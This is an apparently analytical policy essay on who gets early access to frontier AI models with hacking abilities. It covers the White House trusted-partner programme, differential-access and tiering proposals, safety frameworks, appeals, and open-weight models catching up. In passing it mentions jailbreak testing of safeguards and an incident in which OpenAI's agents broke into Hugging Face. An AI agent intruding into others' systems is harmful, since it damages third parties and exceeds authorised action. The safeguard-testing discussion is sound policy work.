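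The framework exempts models with published weights. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reports the same from three people familiar with the policy, and notes that such models don't yet match the best American ones. That may justify the exemption for now, but it will look odd if they catch up. A check before release matters more for an open model, because nobody can recall published weights. Its developer could also give the weights to selected partners early, though any partner could leak them.

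### Who gets in, and who can complain

In September, The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* described the "trusted partner" programme as perhaps one of the most sought-after memberships in corporate America. As of early December, the administration does not appear to have published a list of members, selection criteria, an application form or an appeals procedure.

Under the order, early access is supposed to promote "secure innovation" and protect critical infrastructure. A separate section directs the Department of Homeland Security to help state and local authorities, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. A rural hospital could cite this section when asking for help, but the order doesn't guarantee it a place among the early partners or set out how to ask.

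A rejected company would also struggle to find anyone to appeal to. The order gives no one a right they can enforce against the government in court. The company might try to sue under another law, but it would first have to prove that officials had made a decision about it. OpenAI could say it was waiting for the government, and the White House has already denied giving approvals. By comparison, a company that Anthropic rejects for Mythos at least knows who decided and can apply again.

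The administration's more recent public steps concern developers rather than customers. On 3 December, its AI task force met six companies that had signed an AI accord, including OpenAI and Anthropic. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), a Reuters report, lists deadlines for external auditors, board committees and internal controls, but does not mention how customers become trusted partners.

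### What a short list is good for

Fable's release is the best argument for starting with a few customers, because Amazon reported the jailbreak after the model was open to the public. If Anthropic had started with 20 partners, including Amazon, it could have repaired the filter before most customers depended on the model. A delay is also easier on customers than a withdrawal, because they haven't yet built anything on the new model.

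OpenAI wanted the preview to show whether its safeguards stopped misuse and whether honest users could still work normally. Twenty vetted companies are well suited to testing normal use, since they can report that a filter keeps interrupting a harmless code review, and OpenAI can adjust it. They are less useful for testing whether the safeguards stop misuse, because the people most determined to break the safeguards aren't on the list. OpenAI relied on other tests for that, including attacks by experts and more than 700,000 hours of processor time spent searching automatically for universal jailbreaks.

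The extra time helps only if somebody competent uses it. CAISI gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*, a November Associated Press (AP) report carried by América TeVé. CAISI dismissed one director within days of hiring him in April, and his replacement left after a few months. In August, Congress began asking why it had stopped publishing some of its safety reports. Two former officials told the AP that a White House office had recently asked CAISI to report to it informally. Critics fear that politics could influence CAISI's findings, while others think closer ties to the president might bring it more money.

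Outsiders can't tell whether the 13-day preview made GPT-5.6 Sol safer. OpenAI had already judged that Sol did not reach its "Critical" level for hacking. It argued for caution because tests can't capture every way people might combine a model with other tools. That is a reasonable argument for a short preview, but it would apply to almost any new model, so it doesn't show when a preview should end.

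### Objections

OpenAI objected on the day it complied, writing that such a process "keeps the best tools from users, developers, enterprises, cyber defenders, and global partners". OpenAI wanted to sell its new model, but its point about defenders doesn't depend on that motive. A security team left off the list has to protect its network with an older model during the preview. This adds little risk as long as attackers don't have the new model either.

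John Coleman, legislative counsel at the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, an American free-speech group, called the government's moves a "power grab". In Combs (2026), *OpenAI acquiesces to White House worries about GPT 5.6*, he warned that a few people would control a powerful expressive technology "without democratic transparency and accountability". A 13-day wait seems too short to justify such strong language, but his complaint about accountability is harder to dismiss. No published rule limits the next wait to 13 days or prevents officials from favouring friendly companies. The Register's *Trump's AI E-(I)-O could let feds pick winners and losers* raised the risk of favouritism soon after Trump signed the order. That risk has looked less hypothetical since August, when a federal judge found that the government had punished Anthropic for public criticism. There is no public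 evidence that officials chose OpenAI's customers this way, but there probably wouldn't be any even if they had, because the customer list is secret.

People who disagree about regulation criticised the secrecy. A policy analyst at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, had told The Register that the June order was imperfect but "a step in the right direction". By 10 August, the Cato Institute (2026) was attacking the hidden criteria and list of partners. In September, more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework. In their letter, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026), they argue that a lack of accountability would probably reduce public trust. Officials have a good reason to keep the hacking tests classified, since a published test could help attackers or let developers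 train for it, but that reason doesn't apply to an application form.

Smaller developers have a different grievance. *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google commented on a draft of the framework, although an official said the administration was talking to "many more" companies. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that smaller and open-source developers were largely left out of the August preview. Most of them aren't close to making a covered model, so they lose little today. But the secrecy would hurt a start-up that was getting close, because it couldn't plan a release date or tell investors whether a review might delay the release.

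Allied governments worry about depending on decisions made in Washington. Axios' *AI+ Government* reports that "tech sovereignty" was a prominent theme at the G7 summit in June. When asked whether the restrictions undercut its effort to build an international AI coalition, the State Department replied that American dominance and the protection of critical technologies "are not mutually exclusive". That reply leaves open when a foreign government will get a model, and in August it was still unclear whether foreign governments could become trusted partners.

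Allies get OpenAI's security models through Daybreak. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* lists NATO's communications agency, the EU's cybersecurity agency and national bodies in France, Germany and Poland among those with access, and Ukraine's digital ministry also uses Daybreak. So the American government hasn't shut allies out of advanced models, but OpenAI's account doesn't show whether these agencies ever got a new model as early as the American partners did.

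### What two weeks of early access are worth

No public study measures what the 20 customers gained, and OpenAI named none of them at launch, so outsiders couldn't compare them with their competitors. The available evidence suggests the value of access depends heavily on the customer's business.

Early access helps a company protect its own systems if the company finds and fixes a flaw before attackers get a comparable model. Poland's national cyber response team used OpenAI's models to help find six flaws in the software of MikroTik, which makes network equipment. MikroTik's fixes then stopped attacks that the team had already observed. OpenAI chose this example to promote its product, but it shows that a few weeks can matter when somebody is already attacking. However, the slow repairs in Project Glasswing suggest that a company may find far more flaws in thirteen days than it can fix in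 that time.

For a company that sells software built on AI models, the advantage of early access is more commercial. Windsurf, for example, lost customers in 2025 to editors with better access to Claude Sonnet 4. With GPT-5.6, most competitors had to wait at the same time, and they could still use GPT-5.5 or buy from another provider. But an early partner could have its product adapted to Sol by the day of general release, when its competitors were only starting.

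A single head start of this length is probably worth little to a bank and somewhat more to a maker of coding or security tools. The value grows if the same companies get early access every time. If a provider released a major model every two months and always gave trusted partners access two weeks early, those partners would have a better model than their competitors for almost a quarter of the year. If the partner stage lasted six weeks, which the June order allows, they would be ahead for about 70% of the year.

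## Proposals for safer and fairer access decisions

Providers and officials worked out most of the rules in these cases as they went along. In 2025, before OpenAI and Anthropic opened their security programmes, researchers proposed a more systematic approach called differential access. Providers that follow it try to give defenders more useful access to AI hacking abilities than attackers get, which involves finding defenders to help as well as blocking some users.

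### Differential access

The strategy has three versions, which become stricter as the model becomes more dangerous:

- **Promote Access** suits lower-risk abilities. The provider opens the model widely, perhaps by publishing its weights, and encourages defenders to use it with discounts or technical help.
- **Manage Access** suits medium-risk abilities. The provider vets customers and gives them different abilities according to how far it trusts them, much as Daybreak does.
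- **Deny by Default** suits the most dangerous abilities. Only a few defenders can use the model directly, but its owner can run it for others, for example by staging an attack on their networks and telling them what it found.

The choice depends on the model, the defenders and the provider's goal. The strategy uses a scale from the UK's AISI to rate the model, from 0 (no skill) to 6 (the skill of a well-resourced state). If a model scores 2 on one kind of task and 5 on another, the provider should plan for 5.

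The goal should be specific enough to narrow the choice of defenders. "Fewer flaws in open-source software" leaves too many candidates, while "find the flaws before release" narrows them to the programmers who write the software. The provider then rates defenders on maturity, which is their ability to use the model safely and well, and criticality, which is how much harm an attack on them would do to others.

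### A small hospital applies

A hospital with 80 beds and a security team of two would have high criticality and low maturity. Differential access puts such organisations in the first priority group, alongside the makers of operating systems. But it also recommends giving advanced abilities only to organisations with reasonable security, a clean regulatory record, a way to monitor how staff use AI, and experience of resolving incidents. With such a small team, the hospital may not meet all these conditions despite being a top priority.

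If the hospital applies anyway, it goes through three stages. It first describes the intended use and, for higher levels of access, names the staff involved. The provider or an outside body then checks the hospital's legal status and security practices, and may check the backgrounds of those staff. Approval can expire when the job is done. Finally, staff sign in with a hardware key each time or, for the most dangerous models, at a secured terminal in a controlled building. Working from another organization's building would be impractical for two people who have to look after the hospital's network.

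| Approach | What the hospital might get | Likely obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Promote Access | An assistant that finds badly configured systems | Staff time to fix them |
| Manage Access | A model that can demonstrate an attack on the hospital's own old server | The baseline requirements |
| Deny by Default | A test attack that the model's owner carries out | The cost, and letting an outsider into systems that hold patient records |

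The strategy works around low maturity by using intermediaries. A company that manages security for hundreds of small organisations can pass the vetting once and protect them all. The hospital may not need a dangerous model anyway. Supporters of differential access compared five attacks on critical infrastructure, including the one on Colonial Pipeline in 2021. All five involved bad configuration, and three involved no major software flaw. Colonial Pipeline's remote access, for example, lacked a second sign-in step. Five selected attacks are weak evidence, especially as none was on a hospital, but they suggest that the hospital might gain most from a tool that is harmless enough to need no vetting.

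The approach assumes that a model's test score is a good enough proxy for the danger it poses. Its supporters acknowledge that it would be better to work out in detail who would attack whom and how, but that most of this work hasn't been done. They also haven't shown that the chosen defenders would gain more than attackers, who might break into an approved company and use its access. They warn that tiers could widen the gap between rich and poor defenders.

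### Sorting models into tiers

Toh and Jain base their tiers on the AI system rather than the defender. Tier 1, for learning, contains deliberately limited systems that people may use anonymously. Tier 2, for research and business, adds registration and identity checks as capability rises. Tier 3 contains the most capable systems, which only vetted organisations can use, with their activity recorded.

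They rate each system on capability (C), autonomy (A), the consequences of failure in its field (D), and its declared purpose and safety record (S). Each rating gives a tier from 1 to 3, and the highest one decides:

T = max(T_C, T_A, T_D, T_S)

Suppose the hospital wants an AI agent to watch its network overnight and disconnect infected computers. The underlying model is only moderately capable, which suggests Tier 2. But the agent acts for hours without supervision, which points towards Tier 3, as does its use in a hospital if hospitals count as critical infrastructure. The agent is therefore placed in Tier 3, and a good purpose can't lower its tier.

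Under differential access, the hospital's importance is a reason to help it early, while Toh and Jain treat it as a reason for tighter conditions. Both aims could be met if a small hospital could pass Tier 3 vetting quickly and cheaply, but Toh and Jain don't say what the vetting would involve.

Toh and Jain also give a formula for how widely a system may be available. Access can expand until the expected risk reaches a limit set by a regulator. Wider access raises the risk because it weakens control over users. The approach is sensible, but they give no figures for the risk or the limit, and the curves in their paper are illustrations rather than measurements. A regulator could learn from the formula that access should be restricted as capability rises, but not by how much.

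### What existing tools can enforce

Either scheme needs tools to carry it out. Ansari found that providers already have most of the technology in production, but that doesn't show that the complete controls work.

Ansari also considered who might try to defeat each tool: the developer, the company serving the model, a user, or someone who retrains it. The tools did worst against a company that serves the model and has a state's resources, with seventeen of the twenty rated inadequate and three partly effective. Where providers had built a tool in different ways, Ansari generally rated the strongest version, so a particular provider's protection may be weaker.

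These results also matter for fairness, because the tools mostly let a provider check its customers rather than letting customers check the provider. The hospital can't easily confirm which model answered its request. Sealed hardware that certifies what it has run could help, but when Ansari reviewed the documentation in May 2026, none of the four providers offered this through its model API. OpenAI's Private Inference pilot in November was a step toward this. None of the twenty tools lets a customer contest a suspension.

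### Promises and evidence

Companies describe their controls in safety frameworks, which are published policies for preventing catastrophic harm. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve of these against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that matched the highest score on every criterion would have scored 54% overall.

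Controls on access fall under "risk treatment", where the median was 21%. That category also covers protecting weights from theft, so the figure isn't a score for access control alone. Under the criteria, companies should set paired thresholds, so that if a model reaches a stated level of danger, its safeguards must reach a stated level of effectiveness. For trusted access, a company could promise to approve no more than a certain share of test applicants with false identities. Instead, companies tended to promise that they would develop safeguards later, and most used phrases such as "may consider" for important decisions. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for involving internal auditors.

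Stelling and colleagues assessed what companies had written rather than what they did, so a low score means that outsiders have little to check. It doesn't prove that a company vets customers badly. California law may even encourage vagueness, because the state can fine large developers up to $1 million for violating their own frameworks.

By June 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published fuller versions of these documents, according to *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. The institute credited Anthropic with commitments to third-party audits, but still judged that the companies' frameworks had "weak teeth" because they sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who decides.

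That review stopped on 3 June, before OpenAI introduced the Daybreak tiers and Anthropic published its October rules. OpenAI has since published figures on how much more its models will do for approved customers. Neither company appears to have published how often its vetting wrongly admits or rejects applicants, which outsiders would need to know to judge the vetting.

### Reasons, deadlines and appeals

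The fullest proposal for due process concerns the White House's secret framework for reviewing new models. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, AI policy consultant De Mooy (2026) accepts that reviewing models before release is reasonable but wants officials to follow published rules. She notes that the government has long published which strengths of encryption its export rules cover while keeping its assessment methods classified. Officials could similarly publish which abilities trigger a review and keep the tests secret. By her count, roughly 100 organisations had early access in August.

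Other proposals would give part of the decision to another body. In *Check Before Launch*, the American think tank Third Way argues for mandatory review by CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, or by independent verification organisations. It considers CAISI's budget, which it puts at $15 million, too small for the job. The Associated Press reported a budget of $10 million. The table lists the main proposals and their drawbacks, most of which are inferred from how each proposal would work.

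| Proposal | Who makes it | Cost in speed or secrecy |
|---|---|---|
| Publish what triggers a review and who may have early access | De Mooy | Developers may design models to stay just below the trigger |
| Set a maximum review time, after which the model is released unless officials invoke a specific legal power | De Mooy | Officials may run out of time on a hard case |
| Give written reasons, leaving out only what national security requires | De Mooy | Staff time, and some clues about the tests |
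| Allow an appeal to another government authority | De Mooy | Delay, and more people who see secret evidence |
| Have an independent body certify each system's tier | Toh and Jain | Slower than letting developers decide |
| Make review before release mandatory | Third Way | Every covered model has to wait for a reviewer |
| Let an outside body accredit security experts | Supporters of differential access | Another organisation holds identity records |

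De Mooy's rules mainly protect developers from the government. A hospital needs similar protection from its provider, because the standard contracts offer no independent appeal except arbitration. The provider must still be able to suspend an account immediately during an attack, so it would have to explain the suspension and submit it to review afterwards, preferably within days.

A provider can explain a rejection without revealing exactly which check the applicant failed. It could tell the applicant the type of problem, such as an unreadable document or suspected misuse, and let an independent reviewer see the rest. This would help honest applicants know what to fix, although criminals would also learn a little from it.

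An outside accreditor would be most useful when the applicant competes with the provider, as coding companies often do. If several providers accepted the same accreditation, it could also save time, because an applicant would have to prove itself only once. The accreditor would need income that doesn't depend on the providers' approval, and a way to correct its own mistakes, because one wrong rejection could exclude an applicant from every provider that relies on it.

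Published criteria don't guarantee usable access. *After the Award* (Lavinda, 2026) examined ten programmes that give academics access to advanced AI. Nine stated who was eligible, but six didn't say how long access would last. In eight or nine, the public terms gave researchers no clear way to start their intended work without involving their institution. Lavinda calls the difference between winning access and being authorised to use it the "authorization gap". The study relied on AI-assisted reading of public terms and one university's experience, so it can't show how many researchers were held up. A hospital could easily face the same gap if its lawyers and privacy officers still had to approve the use after the provider had granted access. Lavinda suggests that programmes track the time to first use, which would reveal such delays.

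De Mooy notes that health systems and banks now depend on models that a government can switch off without warning. The deadlines and appeals she proposes might bring a model back sooner, but they wouldn't keep a hospital's software running in the meantime. For that, the hospital needs a substitute model it has already tested. In June, Anthropic's older models kept working, so a customer that had prepared its software for Opus 4.8 could have switched to it.

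A notice period would also help when a provider cuts off access for commercial reasons, though the provider would lose some revenue or capacity. Giving notice would be reckless when an account is being used to attack somebody. But if someone has stolen the hospital's key, the provider can usually cancel that key without cutting off the hospital's other access.

### If published models catch up in six months

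Vetting may delay attackers by only a few months. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the best open-weight model for hacking tasks in October 2026 was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. It matched the best hosted models from six to seven months earlier. In the summer, AISI had estimated the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. An attacker who waits that long can download a comparable model and remove its safeguards without applying for access.

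The restrictions also shut out honest users, who are far more numerous than criminals and more likely to obey the rules. Delaying criminals by half a year keeps the best tools from a freelance tester for just as long. Published models help defenders too. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, another published model, to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* that systems which stop one attack can stop millions more.

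The exact lag is uncertain. In May, Epoch AI estimated that the lag in general ability averaged four months. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, so public scores may overstate the ability of published models. A short lag can also mean a large difference in ability. In April 2026, AISI saw some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had recorded, with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. A published model just short of such a jump could be much less dangerous than one just past it.

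Supporters of gating answer that even a short delay is useful. AISI describes the gap as "preparation time", in which defenders with the best hosted models can act before similar abilities spread without safeguards. In The Next Web's article, Papadatos, one of the researchers who scored the safety frameworks, says that a hospital can't change its tactics in a week as a ransomware gang can. A six-month delay may therefore be more useful to the hospital than to the gang.

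This reply is convincing for abilities such as building exploits, but only if defenders use the time. The slow repairs after Project Glasswing suggest that many don't. Slow vetting wastes more of that time. If a hospital waits two weeks for approval and another eight for its lawyers, it has used ten weeks of a six-month lead before it tests anything. If the process takes six months, the hospital gets no direct benefit from the lead, although repairs by its software suppliers may still protect it.

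The lag can also help determine when to relax a restriction. Supporters of differential access recommend considering Promote Access once published models match a hosted one. Denying the hospital access to the hosted model would then do little to stop an attacker, who could download an equivalent.
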